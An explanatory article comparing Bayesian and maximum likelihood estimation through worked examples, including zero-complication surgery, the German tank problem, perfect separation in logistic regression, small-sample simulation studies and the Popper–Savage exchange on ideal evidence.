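The rule also works badly for some models with several parameters. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a case with many groups of measurements that have different means but the same variance. With two measurements in each group, the rule gives an estimate of about half the true variance. Jeffreys noticed the problem and used a different prior for such models. He did not insist on the rule for the coin either. He wrote in his book that one may as well use the flat prior for an unknown probability, though he later called it "rather unsatisfactory".

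### Mean, median and mode

A posterior can be summarised by a single number in several ways, and the choice depends on the loss function, which measures how bad it is to report one value when another is true. The best value to report is the one with the lowest average loss under the posterior.

If the loss is the square of the error, the best value to report is the posterior mean. The posterior average of the squared error equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the reported value and the mean. The variance is the same for every reported value, so the average is smallest when that value is the mean.

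If the loss is the size of the error, the best estimate is the posterior median, which has half the posterior probability on either side. Moving the estimate slightly to the right increases the error for every true value on the left and reduces it by the same amount for those on the right. The move therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies on the right.

An all-or-nothing loss is zero if the estimate is within a set distance of the truth and a fixed amount otherwise. The estimate that minimises expected loss is the centre of the interval, twice that distance wide, that holds the most posterior probability. For the Beta(8, 4) posterior, this estimate is 0.674 when the distance is 0.2 and 0.694 when it is 0.1. It approaches the mode, 0.7, as the distance shrinks to zero. The posterior mean is 0.667 and the median is 0.676.

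The mode is the least well founded of these for a continuous parameter, because it doesn't minimise any loss function and is only the limit of reports that do. Once the permitted distance is exactly zero, every report has the same average loss, since any single value has a probability of zero. The limit also depends on the scale used to measure the distance. If the report has to be within a fixed distance on the log-odds scale instead, the best report approaches 0.667 as that distance shrinks to zero, although the requirement in the limit is still to be exactly right. The problem does not arise when the parameter has only a few possible values. In the earlier example with five possible coins, reporting 0.7 has a 59% probability of being exactly right, more than any other report.

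The best report does not always approach the mode as the permitted distance shrinks. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, constructed a continuous posterior whose single highest point is a sharp tip at zero. Further along the line is an endless row of plateaus, each narrower than the one before and slightly closer to the height of the tip. The curve falls so steeply from the tip that, for any small permitted distance, some plateau holds more probability than an interval of the same width around the tip. As the distance shrinks, the best report moves off along the row and never approaches the mode. Bassett and Deride also show that a further condition on the shape of the posterior ensures that the best report approaches the mode. Curves with a single hump, such as the coin's posterior, do not have this problem.

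The mean also depends on the scale. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the average log-odds corresponds to a chance of 0.681, not 0.667. This difference comes from the choice of loss, because squared error in the log-odds is not the same as squared error in the chance. Betancourt (2017) notes in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that once the analyst has chosen which quantity to average, the result does not depend on the scale used for the calculation. The median corresponds to 0.676 on both scales. According to Lindley, Jeffreys opposed all point estimates and accepted only the posterior density.

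### A peak with almost no probability

The two-group mixture's likelihood has infinitely high spikes. If all five parameters have flat priors over limited ranges and no two measurements are equal, the posterior density has the same spikes, but there is hardly any probability near them. As the narrow group closes in on one measurement, the height of the spike grows in inverse proportion to that group's standard deviation, while the range of means that keeps the group on the measurement shrinks in proportion to it. The two effects cancel, so the area under the spike stays about the same. The posterior probability that the first group's standard deviation is below 0.001 is therefore about a tenth of the probability that it is below 0.01.

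With many parameters, most of the probability usually lies far from the peak of the density. For example, suppose a posterior is a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, so the 100 parameters are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where all 100 are zero. The squared distance from that point is the sum of 100 squares, each averaging 1, so it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The distance is therefore close to 10. About 95% of the probability lies between 8.6 and 11.4 units from the peak, and the probability of being within 5 units of it is about 10⁻¹⁵.

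At a distance of 10, the density is lower than at the peak by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The probability is still concentrated there because the volume is so much larger. Betancourt illustrates this with a box around the peak and boxes of the same size next to it. The central box has 2 neighbours on a line, 8 in a plane, 26 in space and 3ᴰ − 1 in D dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows like r⁹⁹, while the density falls like e^(−r²/2), so their product is largest at r = √99, or about 9.95.

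| Number of parameters | Probability within 1 unit of the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

The effect matters even for models of moderate size. *Investigating the Hard State of MAXI J1820+070* (2024), a study of a black hole, explains that a random draw from a normal posterior with 24 parameters typically lies about 4.8 standard deviations from the mode. The density there is roughly 100,000 times lower than at the mode. Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, show the same effect with a coin that has a 0.8 chance of heads. In 1,000 throws, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10¹²⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 800 heads. Yet we expect about 800 heads, because more than 10²¹⁵ sequences have exactly 800.

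The peak can still be a good guess for each parameter. In the 100-dimensional example it is also the mean, so it minimises the average squared error. But it can be a bad guess for quantities that depend on many parameters together. If the 100 parameters are the effects of 100 genes, for example, the sum of their squares is zero at the peak but almost certainly between 60 and 150 under the posterior. When the posterior is lopsided, the peak can also be far from the mean.

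A flat prior does not make maximum likelihood the same as Bayesian inference. Loredo and Wolpert compare likelihood with temperature and probability with heat. A small spark is very hot but contains little heat, and the point of highest likelihood can likewise lie in a region with little probability. Maximum likelihood finds that point, while Bayesian inference finds where most of the probability is. A flat prior over many parameters can also be far from neutral.

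### Penalties as priors

Analysts often shift the maximum likelihood estimate on purpose. A regression model predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. With many coefficients and few data, maximum likelihood fits the noise as well as the pattern, and many coefficients come out too large. Penalised maximum likelihood subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood and maximises the result. Ridge regression uses a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso uses one proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

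Since the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, its logarithm is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, apart from a constant. A penalty added to the log-likelihood can therefore correspond to the log of a prior. The ridge estimate is the posterior mode when every coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero, because the log of that prior falls with the square of the distance from zero, as the ridge penalty does. The lasso estimate is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. An analyst who uses a penalty need not believe in the corresponding prior, and many choose the penalty's strength by testing how well the fitted model predicts held-out data.

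Suppose a single coefficient has a maximum likelihood estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 1. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1, the ridge estimate is 0.4. With a Laplace prior whose logarithm falls by 1 for each unit of distance from zero, the lasso estimate is exactly 0, which removes the input from the model. But the full posterior from this Laplace prior has a mean of 0.39, and the coefficient has a 0.70 probability of being positive. The posterior assigns no probability to a value of exactly 0, because the prior is continuous.

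Loredo and Wolpert argue that a penalty only moves the peak of the likelihood, while a prior also lets the likelihood be integrated over a range of parameter values. The penalised estimate alone provides no credible interval, no probability that a coefficient is positive, and no measure of how errors in different coefficients are correlated.

A penalised maximum likelihood estimate does not identify a single posterior. If we multiply the coin's likelihood by the penalty θ(1 − θ), the product peaks at θ = 0.667 on every scale, because a penalty, unlike a density, keeps its value when the scale changes. On the chance scale, this estimate is the posterior mode under a Beta(2, 2) prior, and the posterior probability that the coin favours heads is 0.867. On the log-odds scale, it is the posterior mode under a prior that is flat in the chance of heads, and that probability is 0.887.

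## How far apart are the two answers when there are few data?

After 7 heads in 10 throws, the maximum likelihood estimate and the posterior mean from a flat prior differ by much less than the uncertainty in either. The gap can be much wider when the data limit the unknown quantity on one side only. For example, a run of operations without complications is evidence that the risk of one is not very high, but it can't show how close to zero the risk is. The likelihood is then highest at zero, while the posterior spreads over all the values that remain plausible, and how far it spreads depends heavily on the prior.

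### No complications in ten operations

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation ten times without a complication. If θ is the risk of a complication, the likelihood is (1 − θ)¹⁰, so the maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 0. Its estimated standard error is also 0. But a surgeon with a 7% risk would get through ten operations without a complication almost half of the time, so these zeros don't mean that the operation is certainly free of risk.

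The standard error fails here because the likelihood keeps rising as the risk falls to zero, so it has no smooth peak. Frequentists instead give an upper limit, the risk at which ten operations without a complication would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives θ = 0.26.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) explains this limit to surgeons and gives a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For more than about 30 operations, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. For ten operations, the rule gives 0.30, which is somewhat too high. The article applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.004 to 0.12, depending on the size of the series.

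Other frequentist corrections give slightly different answers. Looney and McCracken, in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, applied eight methods, one of them Bayesian, to 70 tests in which dental equipment never made a nerve stimulator fail. The upper limits on the failure probability ranged from 0.032 to 0.058, and the exact method gave 0.042.

A Bayesian analysis of the ten operations needs a prior. The flat prior gives the posterior Beta(1, 11), with mean 1/12, and the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(0.5, 10.5). If colleagues have had one complication in 100 similar operations, and the surgeon considers their record fully relevant, the prior is Beta(1, 99) and the posterior is Beta(1, 109).

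| Method | Single value for the risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with standard error | 0 | 0 |
| Exact frequentist limit | – | 0.26 |
| Rule of three | – | 0.30 |
| Flat prior (posterior mean) | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| Jeffreys prior (posterior mean) | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| Prior worth 100 earlier operations (posterior mean) | 0.009 | 0.027 |

The flat prior's upper limit is almost the same as the exact frequentist one. It equals the exact limit for eleven operations without a complication instead of ten. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that among the common priors meant to express a lack of information, only the flat prior and one due to Arnold Zellner give limits consistent with the rule of three.

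Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, varied the prior across the family Beta(a, a), which includes both the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior. With ten trials and no events, the 95% upper limit is 0.238 under the flat prior (a = 1) and approaches zero as a shrinks. They concluded that these priors are not really uninformative when no events have been observed. The priors are also unrealistic, since their symmetry puts half the probability on risks above 50%.

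Using a high estimate of a risk to be safe can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that Casey had the disorder depended on the test's false positive rate. Because there had been no false positives so far, the maximum likelihood estimate of that rate is 0, which would make the diagnosis certain. The rule of three gives a high estimate of 3/13,000. With that rate, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of the disorder at under 2%, because the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues used a prior equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. The posterior mean was then 1/14,000 and the probability of the disorder 5.3%. The rule of three, though meant to be conservative, thus made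 the disorder look less likely than it was on the available evidence.

### Counting tanks from four serial numbers

During the Second World War the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942, this method gave an estimate of 327 tanks, compared with 1,550 from conventional intelligence. German records later showed 342, as Simon (2023) recounts in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*.

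In the textbook version, the tanks are numbered 1 to N, the Allies are equally likely to capture any tank, and N is unknown. Suppose the Allies capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. If N is below 60, the probability of capturing these four is zero. If N is at least 60, it is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose four tanks from N. This second probability falls as N grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the smallest possible value, 60.

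This estimate is never too high and nearly always too low. If there are 100 tanks, the highest of four captured numbers averages about 81, and it equals 100 in only 4% of samples. Leo Goodman's correction uses the gaps between the captured numbers. The 56 uncaptured numbers below 60 fall into four gaps averaging 14, and it is reasonable to expect a similar gap above 60, so the corrected estimate is 74. The corrected estimate is unbiased, and no other unbiased estimate varies less.

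With a flat prior over all values of N, the posterior peaks at 60, like the likelihood, but its median is 75 and its mean is 88.5. The mean is the highest of the three because the posterior has a long tail. The posterior probability that there are more than 100 tanks is 0.20.

The prior strongly affects that tail. A flat prior makes a total between 1,000 and 1,999 ten times as probable as one between 100 and 199. If the Allies had captured only one tank, the posterior from this prior would not exist, because its probabilities would add up to infinity. A prior proportional to 1/N gives about the same probability to each doubling of N. Simon uses a flat prior that stops at some maximum, for cases where the Allies know only an upper limit on the number of tanks.

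| Method | Number of tanks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 60 | – |
| Goodman's estimate, with the exact frequentist limit | 74 | 125 |
| Flat prior with no maximum (posterior mean) | 88.5 | 159 |
| Prior proportional to 1/N (posterior mean) | 79 | 124 |
| Flat prior up to 100 tanks (posterior mean) | 73 | 95 |

The 1/N prior gives nearly the same limit as the frequentist method, so most of the gap between 125 and 159 comes from the choice of prior rather than the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods. All the methods assume that each tank is equally likely to be captured. Simon points out that if some were easier to capture than others, this would add uncertainty that none of the calculations include.

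### The variance of a few measurements

The maximum likelihood estimate of a normal distribution's variance is too small on average because it uses squared distances from the sample mean, which lies closer to the measurements than the true mean does. For n measurements, the sum of squared distances from the true mean equals the sum of squared distances from the sample mean, plus n times the squared distance between the two means. The sum around the true mean averages n times the variance. The last term averages the variance itself, since the sample mean has a variance of 1/n of the original. The sum around the sample mean must therefore average n − 1 times the variance, and dividing it by n gives an estimate that is (n − 1)/n of the true value on average. The estimate is on average 1% too small with 100 measurements and 20% too small with five.

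For the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the squared distances from the mean add up to 10. Maximum likelihood gives a variance of 10/5 = 2, and the usual correction, which divides by n − 1, gives 2.5.

A Bayesian analysis can also give 2.5. With a prior that is flat in both the mean and the variance, the joint posterior peaks at a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, the same as the likelihood. But the true mean is unknown, and any mean other than 3 needs a larger variance to fit the same data. Adding up the posterior over all values of the mean gives a curve for the variance alone, which peaks at 2.5. Restricted maximum likelihood, a frequentist method, maximises this same curve. Analysts often use it for models with many groups, where ordinary maximum likelihood can make the variance much too small. According to *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads* (2025), restricted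 maximum likelihood can reduce bias in variance estimates but converges less reliably in complex models.

The rest of the posterior depends much more on the prior than its peak does. With a flat prior on the variance, the 95% credible interval runs from 1.4 to 197, and the posterior mean is infinite. With a flat prior on the logarithm of the variance, the interval runs from 0.9 to 20.6, and the mean is 5. This second interval is identical to the standard frequentist confidence interval. Five measurements rule out a very small variance but put only a weak upper limit on it.

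### When a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly

Logistic regression models the log-odds of an outcome as a constant plus a slope times a predictor. Suppose six patients receive doses of 1 to 6 units of a drug, and only those on 4, 5 and 6 units respond. Any cutoff between 3 and 4 units divides the two groups without error, which statisticians call complete separation.

If we place the even-odds point at a dose of 3.5, the likelihood is 0.22 for a slope of 1, 0.48 for a slope of 2, 0.85 for a slope of 5 and 0.99 for a slope of 10. It keeps rising towards 1 as the slope grows, because a steeper curve gives each of the six outcomes a higher probability. No finite slope is best, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Software that searches for it will stop at some large slope that depends on its settings. A flat prior on the slope doesn't give a proper posterior either, because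 the likelihood never falls as the slope grows and the area under the curve is infinite.

A milder form of separation occurs whenever a cell in a two-by-two table is empty. In a study of hospital patients with traumatic injuries that Looney and McCracken use as an example, none of the 110 who had tested positive for cocaine died, but 30 of the other 769 did. The estimated odds ratio is 0, and its logarithm has an infinite standard error. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells, which gives an odds ratio of 0.11 with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.81. An exact method leaves the estimate at 0 and gives an interval from 0 to 0.72. Only the second interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, so the two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the groups differ.

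David Firth proposed a more general remedy to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, and for logistic regression the penalty is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior. In a two-by-two table, this is equivalent to adding half a patient to each cell. For the six patients, Firth's correction gives a slope of about 1.1, so each extra unit of the drug roughly triples the odds of a response.

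Another option is a weak prior on the slope alone. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) describes the log-F(m, m) priors, which Sander Greenland and Mohammad Mansournia proposed for sparse data. A larger m pulls the slope more strongly towards zero. Unlike Firth's correction, these priors can leave the constant term unpenalized, so they need not pull every patient's predicted risk towards 50%.

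| Prior | 95% prior range for the odds ratio | Estimated slope for the six patients |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | – | infinite |
| log-F(1, 1) | 1/648 to 648 | 2.1 |
| log-F(2, 2) | 1/39 to 39 | 1.6 |
| log-F(5, 5) | 1/7.1 to 7.1 | 1.1 |
| Jeffreys (Firth's correction) | – | 1.1 |

Even the weakest of these priors, which allows an odds ratio in the hundreds, gives a finite estimate. But the slope estimates range from 1.1 to 2.1 depending on the prior, so the estimated odds multiply by anywhere from about 3 to more than 8 for each unit. The six outcomes favour a steep slope but don't limit how steep it can be, so the upper limit comes entirely from the prior.

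### How much of the posterior comes from the prior?

For the operations, we can calculate the difference exactly. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean after n operations is a weighted average of the prior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate, with weight (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the prior mean. After ten operations, that weight is 9% for the Jeffreys prior, 17% for the flat prior and 91% for the prior worth 100 earlier operations.

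A prior with a low weight can still have a large effect if its mean is far from the data. The maximum likelihood estimate here is 0, so the posterior mean is the prior's weight times the prior's mean. The flat prior has a weight of 17% and a mean of 0.5, which gives a posterior mean of 0.083. The prior based on earlier operations has far more weight, but its mean is much closer to 0, so the posterior mean is only 0.009.

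Most models have no such simple formula, so researchers study the question by simulation. They choose true parameter values, generate many small datasets from them, apply each method to every dataset and compare the estimates with the truth. The average error, or bias, can be close to zero if large errors in both directions cancel out. The root mean squared error also includes how much the estimates vary, so it is a better guide to how far off a single estimate is likely to be.

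In the coin example, bias and root mean squared error can favour different estimates. Over repeated sets of ten throws, the share of heads is unbiased, while the posterior mean from a flat prior is biased towards one half. But the posterior mean has a lower root mean squared error whenever the true chance of heads is between 0.14 and 0.86. For a fair coin, its error is 0.132, against 0.158 for the share of heads. For a coin with a 0.95 chance of heads, the posterior mean has the higher error, 0.094 against 0.069.

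### What the simulations found

Much of this research concerns structural equation models, which psychologists use to relate quantities they cannot measure directly, such as anxiety, to answers on questionnaires. Maximum likelihood often fails for these models when samples are small, because the search may not converge or may return an impossible value, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. A Bayesian analysis with a suitable prior avoids such values, so many researchers use it when they have few participants.

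Daniel McNeish warned in 2016 that switching to Bayesian methods does not by itself solve the problem of small samples. In simulations, the default priors in software could give more biased estimates than frequentist methods, especially when the frequentist analysis included a small-sample correction. In *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2020), Smid, McNeish and colleagues reviewed simulation studies that compared the two approaches. They found that very wide default priors can cause severe bias when samples are small, often more than frequentist methods do, and that only prior information can reduce it.

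Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021) replied a year later in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples*. They argued that the variability of an estimate matters more than its bias in small samples, and they presented a Bayesian method that is somewhat biased but has a smaller mean squared error than maximum likelihood.

A later simulation study, *HBMIRT* (Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht, 2024), compared maximum likelihood with Bayesian estimation under two kinds of prior. It used models of test questions in which each question has a slope, a measure of how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers. One prior was wide and fixed in advance. The other was hierarchical, meaning that the slopes of all the questions come from a common distribution whose centre and spread the analysis learns from the data.

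| Method | Bias, 50 people | Root mean squared error, 50 people | Bias, 100 people | Root mean squared error, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.215 | 2.048 | 0.041 | 0.381 |
| Wide prior | 0.968 | 1.730 | 0.321 | 0.651 |
| Hierarchical prior | 0.050 | 0.249 | 0.011 | 0.199 |

With 50 people, the wide prior gave over four times the bias of maximum likelihood, as Smid and colleagues would expect, but a slightly lower root mean squared error. With 100 people, it was worse on both measures. The hierarchical prior was much better than both in every column. The benefit here came from sharing information between questions, and using Bayes' theorem with a wide prior gave little or no benefit.

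The Bayesian estimate also depends on which summary of the posterior is reported. *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch, 2021) compares several point estimates taken from the same posterior, using two simulation studies of small-sample factor analysis, which uses a few hidden factors to explain the correlations between measurements. The posterior mean had a lower root mean squared error than the mode or the median in many conditions. Weakly informative priors made the estimates more stable, even when the priors were mildly wrong.

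Other results are mixed. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) covers data in clusters, such as pupils in schools. When there were few clusters, the Bayesian methods detected real cluster-level effects more often than maximum likelihood did, and gave less biased slopes and intervals with better coverage. The methods hardly differed for effects at the level of individuals, of whom there were many more. *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* covers a slope that relates a treatment's effect on a quick substitute measurement to its effect on the outcome that matters to patients. In those simulations, by contrast, the Bayesian posterior mean had the largest bias and an adjusted frequentist method had the least, though the results may not carry over to other settings.

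In these studies, a Bayesian analysis did well in small samples when its prior contained real information, either from outside the study or from related parameters within it. With a wide default prior, it was often no better than maximum likelihood and sometimes worse. The results therefore do not support a general ranking of the two methods in small samples.

### Priors estimated from earlier studies

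Researchers can base an informative prior on earlier studies instead of personal judgement. In medicine, the spread of results across thousands of earlier trials is evidence about how large treatment effects usually are. Erik van Zwet and co-workers estimated a prior in this way from more than 20,000 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews.

They found that most trials had much less power than planned. Power is the probability that a trial will give a statistically significant result, which usually means an estimate about two or more standard errors from zero. When power is low, only an unusually large estimate can be significant, so the significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect. For instance, if the true effect equals one standard error, a trial has a 17% chance of a significant result, and the significant estimates average about 2.5 times the true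 effect.

A flat prior does not correct this. It makes an effect of a hundred standard errors as plausible as an effect of one, so the posterior is centred on the estimate. Suppose a trial's estimate is two standard errors above zero. With a flat prior, the true effect has a 50% probability of being larger than the estimate and a 98% probability of being above zero. With a normal prior centred on zero whose standard deviation is one standard error, the posterior mean is half the estimate, and those probabilities fall to 8% and 92%.

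This normal prior is only an illustration. The prior that van Zwet and co-workers estimated has a more complicated shape, but it also pulls the estimates of typical trials towards zero. Such a prior suits a new trial only if the trial resembles those in the collection. For a treatment that researchers already know to be very effective, it would pull the estimate down too far.

Regulators now accept some priors of this kind. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek discuss in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. The FDA normally requires a trial design to limit the rate of false positives, calculated as if the drug had no effect. The draft keeps this requirement for Bayesian trials with uninformative priors but drops it for trials with informative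 ones, because an informative prior may already conflict with the assumption of no effect. The guidance focuses particularly on trials in children and in rare diseases, which often have few patients. Gelman and colleagues note the worry that a company could choose a prior that favours its drug. They propose that the analyst should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess its influence on the result.

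### Checking sensitivity to the prior

The simplest way to assess that influence is to repeat the analysis with several priors that informed people might hold and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a hospital will adopt the surgeon's operation only if the risk of a complication is below 5%. After ten operations without a complication, the probability that the risk is below 5% is 0.43 with the flat prior, 0.69 with the Jeffreys prior and over 0.99 with the prior worth 100 earlier operations. Reporting only one of these probabilities would hide that the decision depends almost entirely on the prior.

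One can also ask how strong a prior the conclusion requires. If the hospital requires a probability of at least 0.95, and the prior includes one earlier complication, the prior must be worth at least 50 earlier operations. The hospital can then discuss whether there is a record of that length and whether it is relevant to the new operation. These questions are easier to argue about than whether a particular curve expresses the right degree of belief.

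Varying the prior can also show that an answer is robust, as in another example from Winkler and colleagues. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on X-rays. The old agent caused such reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean for the new agent at 0.15%. They then varied the prior's strength from the equivalent of one earlier patient to 5,000. The 95% upper limit changed a good deal but never rose above 0.4%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.8%. Anyone who accepts that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one can therefore conclude that its risk is well below 1.8%, however strongly they hold that belief.

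The check covers only the priors that the analyst tries. The priors in the contrast agent example all had the same mean and belonged to the Beta family, so the check doesn't show what someone who suspects that the new agent is ten times as dangerous as the old one would conclude. When Winkler and colleagues changed the shape of the prior but not its mean, the upper limits also differed considerably.

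More data reduces the dependence on the prior. If the surgeon's first 100 operations have no complications, the probability that the risk is below 5% is above 0.99 under all three priors.

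## When do the two give different predictions?

People often estimate a parameter to predict something else, such as the next throws of a coin or whether a patient will survive the month. A plug-in prediction treats the point estimate as the true value of the parameter. A posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions from all parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability. The two can differ greatly when predicting a run of identical outcomes or an event that has not yet occurred in the data.

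### Two tails in a row

After 7 heads in 10 throws, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 0.7. If that were the true value, the chance that the next two throws both land tails would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A flat prior gives a posterior predictive chance of 0.128, over 40% higher.

In the simplified example with five possible coins, each coin has its own chance of two tails, and the posterior predictive chance is the average of those chances, weighted by each coin's posterior probability.

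| Chance of heads | Posterior probability | Chance of two tails with this coin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.81 | under 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.129 |

The fair coin contributes more to the total than the coin with θ = 0.7 because, although it is less than half as probable, it lands tails twice in a row nearly three times as often. The plug-in prediction omits the fair coin.

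With the full Beta(8, 4) posterior, the chance that the next throw lands tails is 4/12. If it does, the posterior becomes Beta(8, 5) and the chance of a second tail is 5/13, so the chance of two tails in a row is 20/156, or 0.128. A second tail is more probable after the first because the first is evidence about the coin. In the plug-in calculation, the chance of a tail stays at 0.3 however many tails turn up.

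The gap between 0.09 and 0.128 has two causes. First, the posterior mean, 0.667, is lower than the maximum likelihood estimate. Plugging it in gives a chance of two tails of 1/9, or 0.111, which accounts for 0.021 of the gap. Second, plugging in any single value ignores the spread of the posterior. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the posterior variance adds the remaining 0.017.

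The effect of the posterior's centre depends on the prior, and a prior that favoured heads strongly enough would reverse it. The spread always makes a run more probable, but it doesn't affect a single throw, because the probability that one throw lands tails is the posterior mean of 1 − θ.

| Tails in a row | Plug-in, maximum likelihood | Plug-in, posterior mean | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
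| 1 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0041 | 0.0128 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.000017 | 0.0008 |

The posterior predictive chance of ten tails is nearly 50 times the chance calculated from the posterior mean and about 140 times the chance from the maximum likelihood estimate. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, show that the chance of a run of k tails depends on the posterior averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θᵏ, so each extra throw makes the prediction depend on one more feature of the posterior's shape. In their example, four components share the same unknown chance of failure, which has a posterior mean of 0.1. If that chance is certainly 0.1, the probability that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the probability is about 6.5 in 10,000.

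### Three heads in three throws

If a coin lands heads three times in three throws, the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 1, so the plug-in probability of a tail on the next throw is 0. With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 1), and the probability of a tail is 1/5.

This is an instance of the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After k successes in n trials, a flat prior gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n sunrises without a failure, it gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that nothing else is known, and these assumptions are hard to accept for sunrises.

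The prediction for one throw depends only on the posterior mean, so the whole difference between 0 and 1/5 comes from the gap between that mean and the maximum likelihood estimate. The gap changes with the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, the prediction is 1/8 instead of 1/5.

A predicted chance of exactly 0 is a serious error when the event can happen. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads lands heads three times in three throws 34% of the time, and the plug-in prediction then gives tails a chance of 0 when its true chance is 0.3. The log score, a common way to grade predictions, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. If that probability was 0, the score is infinite, and no later success can make up for it. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, call the plug-in prediction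 "unsafe" because of cases like this.

### A million balanced throws

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that probabilities of belief can't reflect evidence at all, a problem he called the "paradox of ideal evidence". Suppose we know nothing about a penny and assign a probability of 1/2 to heads on the next throw. We then learn that a million throws produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20. The probability of heads on the next throw is still 1/2. Popper concluded that, if probability is degree of belief, the million throws must count as irrelevant to the next one, which he found "a little startling".

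The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage, whose 1954 book had revived the view of probability as personal belief, wrote to Popper on 25 March in a letter quoted in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024). Savage agreed that the probability of one head is the same before and after the evidence, and saw nothing odd in it. But he pointed out that the probability of two heads in a row changes. After the million throws it is 1/4, provided we have ruled out that the coin tends to alternate, whereas for an unfamiliar coin it is not. Someone who started out with 1/4 for two heads, 1/8 for three and so on would be a person "whose a posteriori opinions are not affected by evidence".

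With a flat prior on a coin's chance of heads, the chance that the first two throws are both heads is 1/3, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. After 500,000 heads and 500,000 tails, the chance that the next two throws are both heads is 1/4 plus the posterior variance of about 0.00000025, and one more head barely changes the prediction for the throw after it.

| | Before any throws | After a million balanced throws |
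|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next throw lands heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of two heads running | 1/3 | 0.25000025 |
| Chance of three heads running | 1/4 | about 1/8 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.29 | 0.0005 |

Stigler illustrates the point with a jar of coins that may all be fair, or may be biased in different ways that average out to 1/2. Someone who draws one coin and throws it once can't tell these cases apart, but someone who keeps throwing the same coin can. Stigler thinks Popper attacked a Bayesian who reports only the posterior mean, whereas Savage and others reasoned with whole distributions.

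Popper's reply of 2 April did not address the point about two heads. He said he would have no time to read Savage's book for at least five months, and objected that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with anyone's knowledge or belief. Savage ended the exchange politely, and in 1959 Popper reprinted the argument essentially unchanged. Savage's calculation answers the paradox but does not address the objection about physics, which is a claim about what probability is.

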